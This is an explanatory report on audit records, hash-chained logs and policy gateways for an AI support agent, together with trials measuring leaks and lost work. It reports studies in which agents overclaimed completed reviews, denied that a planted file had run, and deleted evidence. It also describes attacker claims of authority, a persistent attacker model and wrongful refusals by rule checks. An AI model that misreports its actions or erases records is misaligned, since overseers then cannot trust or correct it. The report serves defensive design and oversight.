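### The record of the £38 refund

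| Question | Entry for this refund | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Customer 20417, logged in, in message 1 on ticket 88213 | Gateway |
| Which agent handled it? | Triage agent 4.2, with the versions of its model, form and rule table | Gateway |
| What had it read? | Message 1, this month's two invoices and the record of her line, each with a fingerprint and a time | Gateway |
| What did it propose? | Refund £38 on invoice 70236 to the original payment method | Gateway |
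| Which rule decided? | Rule 12, version 7, accepted it: two payments for one line in one month, and room under both refund caps | Gateway |
| Who approved it? | No person; the head of billing put version 7 into force on 1 September | Gateway |
| What changed? | The payment system returned £38 to her card at 14:03 on 6 October, reference R-5521 | Executor |
| Where is it in the log? | Entries 41,207 (proposal), 41,208 (acceptance) and 41,209 (payment), each with the previous entry's fingerprint | Both |

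Because no person approved this refund, the record names whoever put the rule into force, so that someone is answerable for payments made under it. If a reviewer had approved the refund, the record would show her login, the time of approval and the fingerprint of the proposal she accepted.

The record must show the amount and the invoice as well as the type of action. Munoz, in *draft-munoz-wimse-authorization-evidence-00*, lists the minimum audit fields in the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which include the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the action and the decision. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that these fields omit the details that determine an action's effect. With those fields alone, a £38 refund and a £380 refund could leave identical records.

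The audit record must also list what the agent read, because an investigator often needs to trace a bad proposal to its source. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 simulated agent runs and used the logs to find the step that caused each one. With the full record, they identified the right step in 98.3% of runs. Without the fields that link each step to its inputs and outputs, they identified it in 48.3%, and with only a log of tool calls, in 16.7%. They designed both the record format and the faults, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

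The gateway records reads and refusals too. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the boundary writes an audit entry with each decision. The entry can include the reason for a refusal, but the agent never receives that reason.

### Why the agent must not write the record

An agent's account of its own work is often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap, although nobody had told the agent to hide anything.

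These were file reviews, so the rates may not apply to support tickets, but agents also misreport actions. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes trials in which a planted file could run while an agent worked. One agent denied the file had ever run, although an independent audit had counted 19 executions. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the evidence, and the researchers could reconstruct events only because a separate file-system log had kept it.

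Shah and Kathrotia assign logging to the harness, the ordinary code that runs the model and its tools, and assume that an attacker cannot modify it. A triage agent's harness runs on the agent's own machine, which this design treats as untrusted, so the gateway is a safer choice for logging. The gateway can also list what the agent read, because every answer passes through it. The executor records the payment because only it receives the receipt.

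The company can store the agent's explanation, labelled as the agent's statement, because it may help an engineer find a fault, but it is not evidence of what the agent did or why. If the proposal came from a rule table, the investigator can get a better explanation by running version 7 of the rule on the recorded facts and checking whether it gives the same result.

### A hash chain with three entries

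Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can change its history. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including each entry's fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is an entry, *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint, and || joins the previous fingerprint to the new entry. *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a fixed-length value. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 value.

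A toy version of the fingerprint chain can be checked by hand. Each entry is reduced to four digits. To compute its fingerprint, we write the previous fingerprint in front of those digits, divide the resulting number by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts with a fingerprint of zero. An administrator might later change the rule version from 7 to 8 to hide that the gateway was using an outdated rule.

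| Entry | Digits | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of 3,800 pence | 3800 | 3800 → 809 | 809 |
| Acceptance by rule 12, version 07 | 1207, changed to 1208 | 8091207 → 552 | 8091208 → 553 |
| Payment of 3,800 pence | 3800 | 5523800 → 420 | 5533800 → 450 |

If the administrator changes only the entry, a checker calculates 553 but finds 552 in the log. If he replaces 552 with 553, the acceptance passes the check but the payment fails it, because the checker now calculates 450 where the log has 420. If he also changes 420 to 450, every fingerprint in the log agrees, and only someone who noted 420 beforehand can tell that he rewrote the chain.

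### What a hash chain misses

He could also delete the payment entry. The two remaining fingerprints, 809 and 552, would still be correct, and the log would look as if nobody had paid the refund yet. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genome-design agents, notes that a valid chain stays valid when entries are removed from its end, so it recommends storing the latest fingerprint and the number of entries somewhere else.

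Storing a copy of the log's fingerprints elsewhere is called anchoring, and it works only if the log's administrators can't change that copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that a log run within the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Some designs publish the fingerprints on a blockchain, but a support desk can instead send them to a storage account controlled by its outside auditor.

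*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, notes that the anchoring interval determines how much recent history could vanish without immediate detection. If the support desk writes ten entries for each of its 1,000 daily tickets, anchoring every hour leaves about 417 entries exposed on average, and anchoring every minute leaves about seven. The system should also anchor after every payment, which adds at most 120 anchors a day.

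Anchoring doesn't help if an entry was false when it was written. A compromised executor could pay £380 and record £38, and the chain would protect that entry like any other.

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent takes two actions, both with valid approvals. In the other, it also takes a third action without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log can't tell them apart, and would be wrong about the second if they concluded that every action had approval. Zhao also describes a preprint, *Hearsay*, in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28.

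The remedy for both false and missing entries is to compare the gateway's log with the other system's own log, as described earlier. For payments, each log has to be checked against the other, because an executor entry without a matching payment may mean that the customer is still waiting for her money. Comparing the amounts also reveals false entries, such as a recorded £38 where the payment system shows £380.

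Matching is harder when several programs share an account. Zhao constructs an example in which an agent's signed log contains three external emails, but the mail system shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account, and it's impossible to tell from the records which happened. This is another reason to give each program its own account. Otherwise, refunds a colleague makes by phone could look like unrecorded refunds by the executor.

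Sequence numbers expose smaller gaps. The gateway should assign a number as soon as a call arrives, before it writes anything. If call 512 then leaves no entry, a checker sees 511 followed by 513. If the log assigned numbers only after a successful write, a lost call would leave no gap.

### Records lost when two programs write at once

Entries can also disappear by accident. Jing had several programs write to one log simultaneously and counted the missing records.

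| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| Two | 9.66% |
| Four | 21.93% |
| Eight | 31.32% |

The system gave no warning of the losses. The test also left 12 torn lines in the log, and the software that read the log skipped malformed lines without reporting them. The same system recorded everything when it handled one case at a time, so an ordinary test would have missed the fault.

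Jing's paper is a single-author preprint about one implementation on one Windows computer, so its percentages are a poor guide to how many records another system would lose. But the cause is common enough to take seriously. The gateway and the executor are already two writers, and each may run as several copies. At 10,000 entries a day, the support desk averages about one every nine seconds, so collisions would probably be rare, but they would be more likely during an outage, when thousands of customers write to support within minutes.

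Jing fixed this by letting only one program write at a time, writing each record in a single operation and waiting until the disk had stored it. No records were lost in five repetitions with up to eight writers, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. A support desk can easily tolerate that delay. It could also send every entry through one small logging service, which would prevent two writers from extending the chain from the same fingerprint. The log reader should count any lines it can't parse and report them.

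### Refusing an action that cannot be recorded

If the log is unavailable, the gateway should refuse the call, as the earlier rule from Muruaga requires. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the log and then act without leaving a record.

Vault, a program that stores credentials, already works this way. According to HashiCorp's *Audit Devices*, Vault completes a request only if at least one of its active logs can store the entry. If the company has set up only one log and that log is blocked, Vault stops responding. HashiCorp's *Blocked Audit Logging* adds that there is no workaround until a log becomes writable again.

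This rule makes the agent less available. A log store that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and the agent can do nothing then. If the agent can work with either of two such stores, the expected downtime falls to about 2.6 seconds, but only if the stores fail independently. Two stores on the same network or with the same storage limit often won't. Each store may also hold entries that the other lacks, so the company has to combine them before checking for gaps.

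An attacker could exploit the rule by filling the log until the agent stops. Shah and Kathrotia list flooding among the problems their design does not solve. Limiting calls per ticket and reserving some storage for payments would make flooding harder.

Refusal also can't guarantee a record of an action's result. The acceptance entry can be saved to disk before the executor pays, but the payment can only be recorded afterwards. If the log fails in between, the £38 has been paid but only the acceptance is on record. The executor should keep the receipt and retry the entry, and an acceptance with no recorded result after five minutes should raise an alert.

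### Customers' and employees' data in the log

The audit record should contain the number and a fingerprint of each message and invoice, while the text stays in the ticketing and billing systems. Copying the text into the log would create a second customer database, open to anyone who investigates faults. An investigator can instead use the number to fetch the original and the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed it.

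An ordinary fingerprint doesn't hide a short value. Someone can recover a ten-digit phone number by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number and looking for a match. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed fingerprints, which no one can reproduce without the secret key. For details that investigators must read, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, encrypts the contents by default and lets an operator disclose one event at a time. Someone investigating the £38 refund could therefore see that refund without seeing other customers' refunds.

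Deleting a customer's data would normally break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) avoids this by erasing the encrypted contents and keeping the row. For this to work, the chain has to cover a fingerprint of the contents, so that a checker can still verify it without the erased data. The remaining row may still identify someone, so the customer number belongs in the encrypted part.

The log also shows which proposals each reviewer accepted and how quickly. The company needs some of this data to test whether reviews work, but it should tell staff what it records and prevent line managers from browsing the data. It should also log investigators' searches.

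Entries about reads could reasonably expire after six months, while entries about payments may have to last as long as the accounts they support. If the company keeps the two kinds in separate chains, it can delete the oldest entries about reads and keep the fingerprint of the last one deleted as that chain's new starting value.

### Which legal logging duties apply

The logging duty in Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, not ordinary customer-service agents. It requires those systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Zhao gives the duty's start dates, as amended in July 2026, as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. *EU AI Act Article 12 Delay* (2026) puts the minimum retention period for high-risk systems' logs at six months.

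National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses. Sorting complaints and proposing refunds are not among them. The company could have an Annex III use if it also had the agent assess customers' creditworthiness, or used an AI system to evaluate its reviewers from their log entries.

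The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, do apply to ordinary chatbots. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that they have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delay for high-risk systems. One of these duties is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but it doesn't require keeping logs. A company that serves only British customers would usually fall outside the Act.

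Data-protection law applies to the agent's log in Britain and the EU, whatever the level of risk. The company must limit personal data to what it needs, delete it when it no longer needs it, keep it secure and be able to show that it complies. The law doesn't prescribe the fields in an agent's log. Accounting rules require a record of the refund itself, whether a person or a rule decided it.

Technical standards are not settled either. According to Zhao, the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still under approval.

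### Who reads the record

An audit record does not prevent harm if nobody reads it. At Cline, suspicious failures were visible in the build history for two weeks before the unauthorised release. Auditing means that a named person checks the record on a schedule, and that person should not be someone who runs the agent or the gateway.

| Reader | How often | Task |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | When an alert arrives | Stop payments if necessary and find the cause |
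| Finance team | Daily | Match executor entries and payments in both directions |
| Security team | Weekly | Check the chain against the outside anchors, and read 20 complete records |
| Auditor from outside these teams | Quarterly | Test one written claim about the agent |

A program can do the daily matching and leave only the differences for a person to review. The weekly sample takes an hour at three minutes per item.

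NHIMG, an industry site on credentials for software, recommends alerts for log write failures, full storage, permission errors and logging that is unexpectedly switched off. A broken logging system may be unable to report its own failure, so the gateway should also write a test entry every minute, and a separate machine should raise the alarm if one is missing.

Other alerts should be few enough that somebody reads them. A payment without an acceptance, an attempt to use a decoy credential, or a fingerprint that doesn't match its anchor justifies waking an engineer. A single refused call isn't enough, because at four reads per ticket the agent makes 4,000 reads a day, and if the gateway refuses 1% of them, the engineer would get 40 alerts a day about routine mistakes. A sudden rise in refusals is a better trigger.

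For the quarterly audit, Zhao recommends writing down the policy, the period, the records needed and who or what writes them before looking at any evidence. "We approve every refund" is too vague to test. The auditor could instead test whether every card refund the executor paid between 1 and 31 October was accepted beforehand for the same invoice and amount, either under a rule then in force or by a named reviewer. This test requires the gateway's log and the payment system's statement, plus the login service's log for approvals by a person.

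To support the claim, the auditor has to match every payment to an acceptance. A single payment without one disproves the claim, provided the log of acceptances is complete for the period in which the acceptance could have been made. If the company has lost an hour of the log, a payment from that hour may have had an acceptance whose record is gone. Zhao would have the auditor call that payment undecidable, name the missing record and report its loss as a separate failure.

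## How much protection is gained and how much work is lost

A useful gateway has to stop harmful calls and still let the agent finish most of its legitimate work. Refusing every call would keep the broadband company's data safe but leave every ticket to staff. Millstone and colleagues measured both protection and lost work in a trial of the policy model described earlier, using agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

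### The trial and its outcomes

The agents worked in simulated versions of Jira, a project tracker, and ServiceNow, both containing invented records. The 71 tasks fell into 35 groups of similar scenarios. The researchers ran every task three times with each of 17 combinations of a model and a form of protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. In 20 tasks, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, played an attacker and could reword its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns.

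The main comparison is between agents with six data-handling rules in the prompt and agents with the same rules plus the gateway. A third set had neither. The trial has three main outcomes:

- A *trace failure* means that the log shows at least one of three events: protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect.
- A *fulfilled task* is one where a separate model, acting as judge, decided that the agent had done what the user asked, even if the rules forbade it.
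- *Safe and useful completion* means that the agent made the expected tool call without a trace failure, and that the judge found the permitted work done and no protected fact revealed.

| Outcome | Neither | Rules in the prompt | Rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
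| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules cut exact disclosures in what the agents wrote from 27.5% to 3.7%. They barely affected what reached the model, because an agent has to read a password before it can obey a rule against repeating it.

Most of the trace failures among prompted agents were exposures, in which the model received data it should not have had but often kept it out of its answer. The gateway's benefit is smaller if a company counts only leaks and wrongful changes. Exact disclosures fell from 3.7% to 0.2%, and forbidden changes fell from 5.5% to zero. Exposure still matters for a triage agent because a stranger's text may get the model to repeat what it has read. In the tasks with a persistent attacker, 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone had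 a trace failure, compared with 2 of 227 with both prompt rules and the gateway.

The gateway also reduced the share of fulfilled tasks from 79.1% to 60.9%. Much of this loss was intended, because the policies required the gateway to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for an approval that nobody gave. Even a perfect agent could therefore have fulfilled only 59 tasks, or 83%. If the prompted agents had completed all twelve, those tasks would account for 17 of the 18 lost percentage points. The gateway agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the gateway narrowed a request or trimmed an answer, and 90.0% of the five in which it changed nothing.

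### Why the paired estimate is smaller

The trace-failure rates differ by 57.4 percentage points, but Millstone and colleagues' main estimate of the reduction is 41.2 points, with a 95% interval from 27.7 to 54.9. For that estimate, they compared each task with and without the gateway, averaged the differences within each group of scenarios, and gave every group equal weight. Of the 35 groups, 23 contain one task and the largest contains 12.

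A small example shows the effect. Suppose one group has 12 tasks and the gateway cuts failures by 80 points in each, while three other groups have one task each and the gateway cuts failures there by 20 points. The average over all 15 tasks is

(12 × 80 + 3 × 20) / 15 = 68 points,

but the average over the four groups is

(80 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 35 points.

The second method keeps 12 versions of one scenario from counting as 12 separate findings, so 41.2 points is the better estimate of what the gateway adds across different situations. It does not predict the effect on a real ticket queue, which would have its own mix of situations. The gateway reduced failures in 23 of the 34 groups that contributed to the estimate and made no difference in the other 11. The paired gain in safe and useful completion is 21.8 points, with an interval from 9.5 to 35.2, which is smaller than the 36.9-point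 difference between the rates in the table.

### Adding the controls one at a time

The researchers also added the gateway's controls in steps, using only the Sonnet agent with the prompt rules.

| Controls in place | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing calls, narrowing searches, dropping records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
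| Also masking whole fields and blocking some written values | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also masking patterns in free text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With only the first set of controls, more than half the runs still had a trace failure, because records the agent was allowed to open contained notes, email addresses or passwords that it was not allowed to see. The later steps raised safe and useful completion from 21.8% to 63.0% but lowered fulfilment by about nine points. A support desk that checks only which customer's records an agent may open would miss much of this protection. The final 100% applies only to this test and does not show that pattern masking is reliable in general.

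The gateway seemed to work about as well without the prompt's six rules as with them. For Sonnet, it reduced trace failures from 59.5% to 1.0% without the rules and from 61.9% to zero with them. The interval for the difference between those two effects runs from −12.3 to 12.7 points, so the prompt could still moderately strengthen or weaken the gateway's effect.

### Reviewing the agent's output instead

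Some companies have a second model check an agent's answers. In the trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 read each message from the Sonnet agent and could replace it before the user saw it. With this reviewer, 58.6% of runs still had a trace failure, close to the 61.9% with prompt rules alone. The agent had already read the data or made the change by the time the reviewer saw any text.

Sonnet also fulfilled fewer tasks with the reviewer (58.7%) than with the gateway (66.2%), partly because the reviewer sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. The reviewer needed 930 extra model calls, while the gateway needed none.

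This comparison involved one inexpensive reviewer that saw only the agent's text. A stronger alternative is a model that judges each tool call before it runs. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trained such a guard, which did much better than asking the agent to check its own actions but still missed about 8% of violations. Such a guard may be useful for rules that are hard to write as code. An exact check costs less to run and is more reliable for the rule that an invoice must belong to the customer on the ticket.

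### Two leaks that remained

In 1,065 runs with the full gateway, four final answers contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents had worked out the address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format, which the gateway had not removed. In some cases, the agent gave the address while explaining that it could not disclose it. A support desk's employee addresses can be guessed in the same way, but customers' private addresses rarely follow one format.

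The other leak occurred because the gateway hid a field but let the agent search on it, and the number of matching records confirmed guesses about the field's contents. The gateway lacked the check recommended earlier, which lets a triage agent search only on fields it may read. Limiting every search to one customer also helps, because the counts then reveal nothing about anyone else.

The trial's log recorded no trace failure in the counting case, and the two judge models differed on how much the answer had revealed. The 0.2% figure therefore misses some leaks. The judge models also checked for protected facts in any wording, and found them in 1.6% and 2.1% of answers with the gateway, compared with 8.8% and 8.2% with prompt rules alone. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding counts or limiting the number of related searches, but tested neither.

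### How far to trust the trial

Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system, and they assembled the tasks themselves. They fixed the tasks and scoring before the main run and released their code and transcripts, so outsiders can recalculate the tables. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the trial with new tasks.

The simulated back ends showed exactly what reached the model and what changed, but they were simpler than live systems. One of them also had the query fault described earlier, which affected 116 trials. Excluding those trials lowers the paired reduction in trace failures from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Another 39 runs did not finish, and the estimate ranges from 33.8 to 43.1 points under the least and most favourable assumptions about missing results. Neither problem changes the main finding on protection.

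The figures on completed work are less certain, because they depend on model judges and no person checked the judgments. Claude Opus 4.8 was the main judge and GPT-5 the second, although GPT-5 was also one of the agents under test. The two judges agreed on whether the agent had fulfilled the task in 87.2% of trials. GPT-5 judged the task fulfilled in 72.5% of trials with prompt rules and 56.1% with the gateway. Claude Opus 4.8 found a similar fall from a higher starting point.

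Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may break fewer rules on their own. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 made no forbidden tool calls in 800 trials, while an older model, o4-mini, made them in 96% of trials in one configuration. More obedient models would make fewer forbidden changes, but they would still receive protected data when a permitted lookup returns a whole record, so the gateway should remain better at withholding that data.

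### No false-refusal rate for ordinary tickets

The trial cannot show how often a gateway would wrongly block everyday support work. Millstone and colleagues mostly chose tasks that required the policies to intervene, and only five of the 71 did not. Even if the gateway had wrongly refused none of those five, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate it would refuse none of the five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The 90% fulfilment rate on those tasks doesn't measure wrongful refusals either, since an agent can fail a task without being refused.

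The rate matters because the agent makes several reads per ticket. If the gateway wrongly refused 1% of reads and each ticket needed four, then

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

of tickets would be affected, or 39 of the broadband company's 1,000 a day. At 5% it would be 185. These figures assume that refusals are independent, though in practice one bad rule would probably hit the same kind of ticket repeatedly.

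*Reason Less, Verify More* shows how uneven such rules can be. The study added fixed checks to a customer service agent for a simulated airline and compared each blocked change with the correct solution. A rule on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a change, while a rule on baggage was wrong 40 of 42 times. Across the five rules in the audit, 63 of 320 blocks were wrong, or about 20%. This figure does not measure the share of legitimate calls that the checks blocked.

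A company can measure its own rate of wrongful refusals by running past tickets through the gateway's rules without enforcing them and having staff inspect every refusal. If 300 randomly chosen tickets produce no wrongful refusals, the true rate per ticket is probably below 1%.

### Prompt restrictions against a tool proxy

Uppala's study of the tool proxy described earlier used 200 tasks, divided equally into four kinds: those that name a forbidden operation, those that imply one, those that claim special authority, and those that begin with a legitimate request and add a forbidden one. When no tools were hidden, the models saw between 71 and 182 at a time.

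The separate test in which models could decline to use a tool also included 140 ordinary requests that their permitted tools could satisfy.

| Model | Chose a forbidden tool, no guidance | With a permitted list in the prompt | With the proxy | Ordinary requests handled correctly, prompt | Ordinary requests handled correctly, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
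| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

The proxy didn't refuse any permitted calls the models attempted, so Qwen's 12-point fall must come from how it chose among a shorter list. Haiku scored below 20% in every condition, so these requests are a poor guide to how much support work an agent would finish.

Claims of authority worked best against Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the permitted list. Support desks regularly receive such claims, and an honest customer may believe that a colleague has approved something.

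Uppala worked alone, used one version of the restrictive prompt and tested two small open models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a current system. A better prompt might also fail less often. But the models differed enough that a company relying on the prompt would have to measure its failure rate again whenever it changed models.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also supports the general finding about prompts. Adding company rules to the prompt reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The agents lacked facts they needed to apply the rules, such as information about the people or files involved. A gateway can look up those facts, which gives it an advantage even over a model that always tries to obey.

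Strict prompts can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) told agents to stop and ask before certain changes. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks with harmful side effects fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share that reached the user's goal fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Goal completion fell by 13 to 14 points with two other models. These tasks differ from Millstone and colleagues', so the losses can't be ranked against the gateway's.

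### When blocking a call saves the task

A gateway can also help an agent complete more work correctly. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, an airline's tools accepted any well-formed change, including ones the airline's policy forbade. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures left wrong data in the system without producing an error. Four fixed checks raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. In an unrepeated test with GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%.

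Success rose on the airline benchmark while fulfilled tasks fell in Millstone and colleagues' trial, but the two studies measure success differently. On the airline benchmark, a forbidden cancellation is a failure, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to succeed. Under Millstone and colleagues' fulfilment measure, a forbidden update can count as a success, so blocking it lowers the score. Their measure of safe and useful completion, which is closer to the airline benchmark's, also rose.

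The gain depends on the tools. In the same benchmark's retail domain, where the tools already enforced many of their own rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with additional checks, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the checks had a mistake that blocked legitimate second attempts.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested a support agent during a simulated service outage. Policy allowed a refund only after the agent had opened a ticket and the customer had declined two other remedies. Without a gateway, the agent issued the refund too early in 9 of 30 runs. With one, it never did, and successful runs rose from 20 to 27. The researchers work for Skilder, which sells a system of this kind. In the version that used Skilder's product, enforcing the rule cut early refunds from 5 to 0, but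 successful runs fell from 25 to 24. Thirty runs across six models are too few to settle how much completion improves.

The same study shows that an agent can still make unauthorised payments within a spending limit. A customer demanded a $1,200 refund that the agent should have passed to a manager. With a $500 limit in place, no larger refund went through, but in 9 of 60 runs the agent paid $500 that nobody had agreed to. Preventing those payments would take another rule, such as requiring the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorisation.

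Whether a blocked agent recovers also depends on what it learns from the refusal. The airline checks gave a reason, and the researchers say this may account for some of the improvement. The broadband company's gateway returns a generic failure, which protects hidden data but may leave the agent not knowing why it was blocked. The gateway could safely return the reason for rules the company already publishes, such as the deadline for requesting a refund.

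### How much triage needs no live change

The agent's five triage tasks change only the ticket, so it can still do all of them without production access, though a wrongful refusal can interrupt them. Work may be lost after triage, when a customer wants a refund, a cancellation or a repair.

Customer-service benchmarks give only a rough idea of how common those requests are. *CAST* (2026) describes the tools in τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated retail and airline conversations. Eight of the 15 retail tools and seven of the 13 airline tools make no changes. But these counts don't measure how often customers need each tool.

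*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that in τ²-bench, a newer version, the correct response to 24 of the 50 airline tasks is to refuse, while the other 26 require a change. Nearly half the tasks therefore need no live change, but only because the benchmark's designers wanted to test whether agents follow rules. Real customers do not ask for forbidden changes half the time. *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes that the telecommunications tasks also include steps that only the customer can take. A triage agent can explain a step of this kind, such as restarting a home router, without any access to the line.

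Two benchmarks examine whether an agent follows the correct procedure. *CXBench* (2026) scores the procedure separately from the outcome, because an agent can reach the right result while skipping a required confirmation. *Beyond IVR* (2026) found that an agent guided step by step through a workflow was more reliable than one with a fixed prompt. This finding supports using a rule table for routine cases, but it does not show what share of real tickets are routine.

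Surveys show that many customers want more than advice. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person when a company uses generative AI. IT-Online's *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (2026) adds that 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them, and that the figure for business customers is 74%. The 58% and 74% count people who have done so at least once, so they don't measure the share of requests that need an action. They also don't separate AI systems that make the change themselves from those that pass the request to other software. Gartner's analyst recommends the second arrangement, with the AI handling the conversation and conventional automation completing the transaction.

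In a separate survey of senior leaders between January and April, Gartner (2026) found that only 24% of those in service and support could show positive financial returns across their AI projects. The survey did not compare agents that can change live systems with agents that can't, so it is not evidence for either design.

Figures from suppliers are consistent with this but deserve more caution. Talkdesk's press release *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience* (2026) claims that 98% of organisations have deployed AI somewhere in customer service but only 15% can use it to resolve requests from start to finish, a gap that Talkdesk sells customer-service software to close. Avaya, another supplier, reports in *AI's Real Promise* that when American consumers were asked about a duplicate charge, the same problem as on the broadband ticket, 37% wanted AI to prepare a correction and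 ask for their approval. An agent that can only propose a refund can do that, although the customer's approval does not replace the company's own check.

The earlier figure of 12% of tickets needing an action is an assumption, because none of these sources reports the share of real tickets that need no live change. A company can estimate its own share by having staff sort 400 randomly chosen closed tickets into four groups: those that needed only an answer, those that also needed a lookup, those that needed an action on the list of proposals, and those that needed something else. If 12% needed an action, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The first two groups need no live change. The third loses little, because a rule or a reviewer can approve the proposal. The fourth shows how much work the agent must leave to staff and which additions to the list would reduce it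 most.
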